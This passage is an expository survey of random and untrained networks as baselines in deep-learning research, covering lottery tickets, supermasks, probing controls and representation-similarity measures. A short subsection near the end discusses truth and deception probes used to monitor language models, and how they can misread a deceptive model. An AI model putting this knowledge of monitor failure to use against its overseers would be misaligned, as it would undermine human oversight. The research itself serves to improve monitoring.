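Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently found that shuffling masks within layers made no difference. They also pruned networks using data with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained the resulting sparse networks on real data, with no loss of accuracy. They then replaced the pruning scores with a simple formula for the share of weights to keep in each layer. In a residual network with L layers, the share in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l +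 1), except in the output layer, where they kept 30%. With 32 layers, the share kept in the first layer is about 3.5 times that in the sixteenth. They chose which weights to keep within each layer at random and called the resulting networks random tickets.

The table compares methods on a ResNet-32 with 98% of its weights removed. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
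|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 88.9% | 60.2% | not tested |
| SNIP | 87.9% | 48.0% | 32.1% |
| GraSP | 89.2% | 59.3% | 39.4% |
| Random ticket | 89.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% |
| Full network | 94.6% | 74.6% | 62.9% |

Random tickets were at least competitive with the other methods. Su and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on the data, but they designed it after studying what shares of the weights those methods kept.

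Individual weights matter once the network has learned something. Su and colleagues tested a method that keeps the trained weights of the pruned network and repeats the whole training schedule. With 95% of the weights removed, a ResNet-32 reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shuffling the trained weights among the kept positions reduced this to 91.3%, about the same as an ordinary lottery ticket. Frankle and colleagues found that pruning later in training made SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling and redrawing. The failure to select individual weights is thus specific to untrained networks, at least for these methods.

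*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) offers a statistical explanation. In a small network, reinitializing and shuffling didn't change the distribution of weights in each layer much, but random pruning did. This fits the idea that only the layers' overall statistics matter before training, but it doesn't explain why no individual connection is worth keeping.

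Later work suggests that there are better ways to choose which weights to keep. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) searches for the mask as a whole instead of scoring weights one by one, and adjusts it until the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the dense network. The masks it finds at or near initialization outperform shuffled versions of the same masks.

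*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the controls on masks from iterative pruning, including in networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling the masks within layers and redrawing the weights both gave accuracy close to the winning ticket's, so the proportion of weights kept in each layer again accounted for most of the benefit. Redrawing lowered accuracy slightly less than shuffling did, which suggests that the positions of the connections also matter a little.

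In pretrained language models, the particular subnetwork may matter even less. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large enough random subset of parameters is sufficient for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models have already learned a great deal, so the result is weak evidence about random initial weights.

Researchers have also lost some of their early hope that tickets would reduce the computation needed for training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes tickets as real but of little practical use, because they are so hard to identify before training. Frankle himself now thinks people shouldn't work on them as a research area.

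### Masks that make a random network accurate

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained the sparse network after choosing the mask. Zhou and colleagues also tested masked networks without training them further. A random network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. When they removed the weights that had ended up small after training and kept the others at their random initial values, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Keeping only the weights that had ended up large and still had their original sign raised it to about 80%. They call a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance a supermask.

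They then learned the mask directly by gradient descent:

1. Freeze every weight at its random initial value and give it an adjustable number s.
2. Convert s into a probability between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function.
3. Keep or remove each weight at random with this probability, and measure the error on a batch of training images.
4. Adjust every s to reduce the error, and repeat from step 3.

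Removing weights also weakens the signals that pass through the network. In some experiments, Zhou and colleagues compensated by scaling up the remaining weights, for example multiplying them by four if the mask kept a quarter of a layer's weights. The first row of the table is for handwritten digits, and the other rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mask based on trained weights | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
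|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent updates the scores but not the weights. In a random Wide ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with extra-wide layers, they found a subnetwork that has fewer weights than a trained ResNet-34 and matches its accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured 73.3% accuracy for a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

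As the random networks grew wider and deeper, the accuracy of their best subnetworks approached that of networks with learned weights. A larger network has more random weights from which to select a subnetwork.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a machine translation transformer from a single layer of random weights, applying a different mask to those weights for each layer of the transformer. The masked network scored 29.5 on a small dataset and 17.3 on a larger one, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. These were about 85% and 63% of the scores of fully trained transformers. Pretrained word embeddings raised the scores to 34.1 and 25.2, or 98% and 92% of the trained scores, so much of the network's success on the larger dataset depended on what the embeddings had learned.

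### Why a good mask should exist

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a smaller trained network, without any changes to its weights. Malach and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020, using a random network twice as deep as the trained network it imitates. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) reports that the random network's width grows as a polynomial in the size of the trained one. Pensia and colleagues then reduced the required width by drawing on the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

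Suppose the trained network multiplies a positive input x by a weight of 0.43. The random network has a layer of ReLU units in place of this single connection. Unit i receives x through a random weight aᵢ and passes its output on through another random weight bᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, the unit contributes aᵢbᵢx, so the whole path acts like a single weight aᵢbᵢ. For example, 0.5 and −0.7 give −0.35. After the mask has removed the units with negative aᵢ, the products on the remaining paths might be:

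0.62, −0.35, 0.17, −0.08, 0.29, −0.51

The closest single product is 0.29, which is off by 0.14. But keeping the first three paths gives 0.62 − 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.44, which is off by only 0.01. Six paths have 64 subsets, and each additional path doubles that number, so the subsets' sums quickly fill the range of possible values.

With single products, greater precision requires many more candidates. If the products are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only one in 100 lies within 0.01 of the target, and one in 10,000 lies within 0.0001. With subsets, the number of paths needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). Going from 0.01 to 0.0001 would ideally take about seven more paths, because each path doubles the number of subsets and seven doublings multiply it by 128. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) uses the same construction for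 weights that can take only a limited number of values.

To imitate a whole network, the mask repeats this for every weight. Two random layers replace each trained layer, so the random network has to be twice as deep. For a trained network with l layers of n units each, *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) gives Pensia and colleagues' bound on the extra width as a factor proportional to log(n·l). With ten layers, increasing the units per layer from 1,000 to 10,000 raises this factor by only a quarter.

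In a full network, each unit in the added layer also receives input from many units below it, and the mask has to cut all but one of these connections, which removing whole units can't do. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) finds an exponential gap between removing units and removing individual weights. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theory to the attention layers of transformers.

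The theorems show that a good mask exists but provide no practical way to find it, because the construction starts from the weights of an already trained network. Edge-popup and similar methods search for a mask without those weights, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will succeed.

### Choosing a mask is a form of training

A random network contains the solution to a task only in the sense that one of the many subsets of its weights is a solution. In the example, the chosen subset was there from the start, but so were 63 others, nearly all of them worse. Specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 means choosing among 100 intervals, which takes between six and seven bits. The mask for the six paths has six bits, and it now holds the information that was in the trained weight.

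A mask can hold a lot of information. The mask for Zhou and colleagues' fully connected network has 266,000 binary entries, while the labels of their 55,000 training images contain at most about 183,000 bits. Learned masks can also overfit, as trained weights can, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop training the masks early for their networks with four and six convolutional layers.

They also found that masks based on trained weights partly repeat what training did. Magnitude pruning is likely to remove a weight that shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 during training, and zero is closer to that weight's trained value than 0.05 was. To test this, they set pruned weights to zero only if training had moved them toward zero, and froze the other pruned weights at their initial values. The resulting networks trained as well as ordinary tickets under light pruning and better under heavy pruning. When they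 did the reverse, zeroing the pruned weights that had moved away from zero, the networks did much worse.

A network with a learned mask is therefore not an untrained baseline, even though each of its weights is either random or zero. To create an untrained baseline, researchers can apply random masks to the same weights, keeping the same share of weights in each layer as the learned mask does. When Zhou and colleagues applied random masks to their randomly initialized network for handwritten digits, its accuracy stayed at about 10%.

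## Probing experiments with random encoders as controls

A probe, unlike a learned mask, leaves the network unchanged. But researchers train the probe on labeled examples, so its accuracy still depends on more than what the network has learned.

A researcher can probe an encoder for parts of speech by training a probe on labeled sentences. The probe takes only the encoder's vector for a word and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else.

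A high score may mean that the encoder has sorted words by their role in the sentence, but the input also helps, since most words have one usual part of speech. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that giving each word its most frequent tag is correct 89.9% of the time in a standard collection of newspaper sentences. With enough parameters and examples, the probe can also memorize the usual tag of every word it recognizes, or learn which combinations of neighboring words go with which tag. A probe on an untrained encoder has these same advantages.

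### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, probed sentence encoders for ten properties, using 100,000 training sentences for each. They compared untrained encoders with encoders trained on seven tasks, including translation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). All encoders used the same trained word vectors, so only the layers above these were random in the untrained encoders. The table gives accuracy on six of the properties for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's highest activation.

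| Property | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Trained on translation | Trained on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% | 87.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Singular or plural object | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 70.5% |
| Whether two neighboring words have been swapped | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 65.1% |
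| Whether one word has been replaced | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

For tense, the word vectors explain nearly the whole score. In 95% of the test sentences, most verbs have the same tense as the main verb, so an average over all words is enough to identify it. The score for detecting a replaced word is harder to explain. Averaged word vectors do little better than guessing, which gives 50%, while the untrained encoder does as well as the one trained on translation. An untrained LSTM that keeps only its final activations scored 51.1%, so picking out the highest activations seems to be important. The untrained encoder marked 83% of sentences as altered, and Conneau and colleagues could find no clear reason for its judgments.

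The encoder trained on inference did worse than the untrained one on all ten properties, but it was the best of the trained encoders on practical tasks such as classifying reviews. Training had made it more useful in ways that the ten probes didn't measure.

The baseline also depends heavily on the architecture. When probed for the sequence of main phrases, three architectures trained on translation into French scored between 78% and 82%. Their untrained versions scored 76.3%, 71.8% and 47.5%, so training added about 5, 10 and 30 points respectively. A researcher who used another architecture's baseline could badly misjudge the gain from training.

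### How many examples the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman randomized the word vectors as well as the LSTM layers. They probed for parts of speech and for 1,327 types of supertag, which describe how each word combines with the words around it. They also repeated the comparison with less training data for the probe. The trained encoder in the table is a pair of language models, one for each reading direction, trained on 63 million sentences. Both encoders' scores come from the first layer, and the random score is the better of two seeds.

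| Property and share of probe training data | Most frequent tag | Random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe's training data was cut to 1%, or roughly 400 sentences, the trained encoder's lead on parts of speech grew from 3 points to 20. The theory of random features predicts this, since random features can support the same predictions as learned ones but need more examples. The ranking of the encoders can also change with the amount of data. An autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input sentence, scored 91.8% with all the data, below the random encoder, but with 1% of the data it scored 80.1%, above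 the random encoder's 74.5%.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on random encoders memorize which words occur together and how they are tagged. To check whether random encoders supply the information this memorization requires, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single activation vector. Probes on the random encoders did better than probes on any trained encoder. Training therefore seems to replace some information about exact words with information about grammar, which a probe can use after seeing far fewer examples.

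The first layer was better than the second for parts of speech in the random encoders as well as in most of the trained ones. The architecture may therefore be responsible, which casts doubt on the common interpretation of such differences as evidence that training puts simple grammar in the lower layers.

### Probes for whole parse trees

Another way to limit the probe's contribution is to make it too simple to learn the task alone. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this for parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog with fleas barked", one link joins "dog" and "barked", although two words stand between them. "Fleas" and "barked" are neighbors in the sentence but three links apart in the tree. The probe is a single matrix B. Training adjusts it so that, for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words,

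|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The researchers then join the words of each new sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance and count its correct links.

| Representation | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Every word simply linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors | 26.8% |
| Random LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

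The first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, beats a random layer of the same design by 17 points at predicting syntax trees, even though the probe had the full training set. The comparable gap for parts of speech in Zhang and Bowman's experiment was 3 points. The random layer's trees were mostly simple variations on a chain linking each word to the next, so word order and the words themselves account for much of its score.

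*Perturbed Masking* (2020) trains no probe and instead builds trees from how strongly hiding one word changes BERT's representation of another. On two collections of sentences, a random BERT got 16.9% and 10.2% of the links between words right, and the trained BERT scored 41.7 and 31.5 points higher. But the trained BERT was only modestly better than linking every word to the next. When a rule this simple does that well, researchers need to report it alongside the random network, which may be the weaker baseline.

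### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution directly. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

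The table compares the two layers of ELMo with a random LSTM that uses ELMo's trained word vectors. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Random LSTM | Nonlinear | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
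| ELMo, layer 1 | Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Nonlinear | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random tags, so its extra capacity was used almost entirely for memorization. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, mostly did not help.

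With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer beats the random LSTM by just 0.3 points on real part-of-speech tags, and with a nonlinear probe it scores slightly lower. But words are harder to memorize from ELMo's second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that its accuracy must depend more on something other than word identity. A researcher with only the untrained baseline might instead conclude that this layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. An untrained encoder is an imperfect control for memorization because it makes memorizing easier, so comparing against it can understate what training added.

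Selectivity can't replace the untrained encoder either, because a probe can be selective even when the encoder has learned nothing. A linear probe on the random LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Selectivity helps a researcher judge whether the probe could have succeeded by memorizing, but they still need an untrained encoder to find out whether the encoder's training was necessary.

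*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags isolate the probe's contribution. If the probe alone could learn these tags, it should do equally well on any representation. But in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scores from 65% to 76% on random tags, depending on the representation.

Researchers can also adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations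 at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled-label control. The average lead was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. Their simpler method, the online code, works as follows:

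1. Send the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples with a fixed code. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Send the next, larger block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all labels have gone through, and add up the bits.

With 48 parts of speech, encoding a label takes 5.6 bits at first. Once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, it takes 0.15 bits. The total number of bits is small if the probe predicts well after training on few examples. Zhang and Bowman compared encoders at three amounts of training data, while the online code combines results from ten amounts into one number.

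Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The table shows first-layer results, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code length, trained | Code length, random | Code length, word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
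| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

Voita and Titov argue that code length clearly distinguishes trained encoders from random ones, while accuracy barely does. For parts of speech, though, much of this contrast depends on whether one compares accuracies or error rates. The random encoder's error rate is 4.3%, nearly twice the trained encoder's 2.2%, while its code is only 1.5 times as long.

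The case for description length is stronger where probes score higher on random tags than on real ones. When Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task on ELMo's word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000, since the probe could learn a word's random tag only by seeing that word. Accuracy was higher on random tags for eight of the ten probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten.

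Code length can mislead when trained encoders are compared with random ones. The paper's other method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. By that measure, ELMo's second layer needed a slightly longer code than the random one for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, although its accuracy was higher. Description length also needs a baseline. ELMo cut the code for parts of speech from 462,000 to 192,000 bits, but random layers achieved more than half of that reduction.

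### Information that was already in the sentence

A more radical objection to probing is that no encoder can add information about its input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define what a representation R reveals about a property T as their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing can lose information but never create it, so BERT's vectors can't reveal more about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gets different vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so they can't reveal less either. BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text.

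On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found the property in the representation or learned the task on its own. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one only underestimates the information. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

The argument also applies to random encoders, provided they give every sentence different vectors. With a perfect probe and unlimited data, the trained and untrained encoders would score the same on every property. The trained encoder's gain over the untrained baseline therefore measures how much easier training made the property to extract, for a particular kind of probe and amount of data, rather than how much information training added. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a sensible goal and call for a rigorous definition, for which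 description length is one candidate.

Their own measure, the gain, is the information in BERT's vector minus the information in a vector that depends only on the word. It measures how much the word's context adds. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits with fastText word vectors, which are trained on text, and to 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. With word vectors learned only during probe training, 0.64 bits remain, and the gain rises to 0.41. For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in all eleven but never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty.

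In some languages the measured gain was negative (−0.13 bits in Turkish), which is impossible for a true gain in information. The probes had too little data to extract everything from BERT's vectors, so even this measure partly reflects how easy the information is to extract. An untrained encoder serves a different purpose from these word-only vectors because it mixes in context without having learned how.

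### Tests against 100 random networks

Most of these studies used only one or two random encoders, which is too few for a significance test. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran their Monte Carlo test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each, and the results differed greatly between tasks.

In the first experiment, linear probes trained and tested on 1,000 sentences predicted whether a film review was favorable from BERT's activations, averaged over all words. Probes on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, that means at least five of the 100 random networks matched BERT at each layer. BERT's lead grew toward the later layers, so the result doesn't show that training made no difference.

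In the part-of-speech experiment with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues caution against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the input words and random layers preserve it. The evidence for the middle layers is also limited, because 100 random networks are too few for any layer to pass a significance test corrected for testing twelve layers.

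The remaining test examined the world-model claim that language models represent where places are. The probes predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on place names. In this test, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, and only the layers above were random. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, because names contain hints about location and the embeddings had learned some of them. After the random layers, the score fell to about 0.38. The last trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, so the correction for the number of layers hardly matters.

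But a layer that passed on the embeddings unchanged would also beat the random layers' 0.38, because random layers degrade their input. To show that the trained layers add geographical structure, a researcher also has to compare them with the embeddings' 0.45. If the control's embeddings had been random too, the comparison would have counted all the information in the trained embeddings as an effect of training, and more of the probe's success would have seemed to come from the upper layers.

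### Board positions in Othello

Trained and random networks differ much more when the property takes several steps to compute. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on move lists from 20 million random Othello games, without giving it a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

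They then probed for whether each square was empty, black or white. Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves. The color of its disc is harder to work out, because a disc changes color whenever the opponent traps it between two of the opponent's own discs, which can happen many times in a game. The table gives the share of squares that the probes got wrong. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

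| Probe | Random network, layer 1 | Trained network, layer 1 | Random network, layer 7 | Trained network, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 21.9% | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 25.5% | 11.3% | 26.2% | 1.7% |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error on the trained network's seventh layer from 22.2% to 1.7%, but hardly helped on the random network. If the probe were computing the board from the moves, the error should have fallen on the random network too, since information about the moves survives there. The untrained control is especially convincing here because the more powerful probe widened the gap between the trained and random networks, whereas it had narrowed the gap for parts of speech.

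With linear probes, the trained network's advantage over the untrained one was only 5 to 8 points, and Li and colleagues concluded that it had no simple linear representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found one in the same network by labeling discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. With the earlier labels, linear probes had missed most of what training changed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

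Even if a probe does much better on a trained network than on random ones, that doesn't show that the trained network uses the information the probe finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that how well probes recover syntax from language models doesn't explain how well the models do on targeted tests of grammar. To test whether their network used the information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe reported a different color for one square. The network's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the information, which a comparison with random networks can't provide.

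### Truth probes and ambiguous labels

Researchers hope to use probes for truth and deception to monitor language models. Some of these probes have worked very well on new examples of deception, but others have scored below chance, which might suggest that a deceptive model no longer represents the truth in the same way. A comparison with an untrained network can't reveal this problem.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers often train the probe on examples in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the one the task prescribes, so the probe may have learned to detect either. When the task calls for a false answer, a probe that detects the prescribed answer will appear to label true answers false and false answers true.

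A trained network could beat 100 random ones on the original examples whether the probe detects the true answer or the prescribed answer. To tell which one it detects, the researcher needs examples in which the two differ.

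## Measurements of similarity between trained and untrained networks

A probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen. To find out how much training changed a network overall, or whether two networks ended up alike, researchers compare whole representations. Most methods compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs rather than comparing the networks unit by unit, because networks with different seeds may compute the same feature in different units or spread it over several.

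### Centered kernel alignment and canonical correlation

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. A researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

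CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. Listing the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each network, then taking the cosine similarity of the two lists, gives the same number. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

Suppose two networks with two units each receive four photographs:

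| Photograph | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dark cat | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Bright truck | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Dark truck | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 36, for the two brightness units. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore 36² / (36² + 4²) = 1296/1312, or 0.99, even though a linear readout can distinguish cats from trucks only in network A.

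Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. In the example they are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, typically those that account for the last 1% of it, which doesn't change the score here. PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations, and its score is 0.75.

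Plain CCA ignores how much activations vary along each direction, so rescaling individual units doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 images and 2,000 units, a trained layer and an untrained one would generally get identical scores when compared with a third network.

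### Matching layers across seeds

To choose between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They used each measure to find the layer in one copy most similar to a given layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, the match was correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. On translation transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and PWCCA did better than linear CKA at some points in the network.

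The matching test used only trained networks, so it can't show how much of the correspondence comes from the architecture. In a separate comparison, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers. Both were much less similar to untrained networks, which is evidence that the shared representations require training.

### Why untrained networks can score high

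Two untrained networks can have a high CKA. Very wide random networks have almost the same kernel whatever their seeds, so their inner products nearly match, and their CKA approaches 1 as they get wider. A trained network whose early layers preserve much of the original similarity between inputs will also have a fairly high CKA with both.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be high even for unrelated representations if there are many units and few inputs. For two sets of independent Gaussian noise, each with n inputs and d units, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.89 for 8,000. The effect is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions than there are units. Researchers can reduce it by using more inputs or a debiased formula, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures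 in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends.

A few dominant directions can also determine the score. In the example with four photographs, the brightness unit has nine times the variance of the other unit, and it counts 81 times as much in CKA because the formula multiplies the variances from both networks. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing only the leading component of a representation reduced its CKA with the original from 1.0 to 0.27. If the leading directions reflect something as simple as brightness, random filters may preserve them about as well as trained ones.

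### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, tried to remove the inputs' contribution to the measured similarity between networks. They computed the similarities between the raw inputs and between each network's representations of them. They then used regression to remove the part of each network's similarities that was proportional to the input similarities, and computed CKA on the remainders.

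The first example used two random networks, each made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The layer has more units than there were images, which may also have inflated these scores.

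Cui and colleagues then built a null distribution from all pairs among 50 random networks, which they made either by adding even larger noise to the trained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. They tested whether an ImageNet network and a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were significantly more similar than the random pairs. The table gives the share of 50 trained pairs that were significantly more similar in each block of layers.

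| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third block, either all the trained pairs passed with ordinary CKA or none did, depending on how the researchers had randomized the weights. The correction removed this disagreement but hardly helped from the fifth block on. Cui and colleagues suspect that the deeper layers do differ, since ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. Two trained networks can be less alike than two random ones because each has learned something different, while the random ones still share the arrangement their architecture produces by default. So even though pairs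 failed in the deeper blocks, those layers may still have learned something.

### Changes that CKA misses or exaggerates

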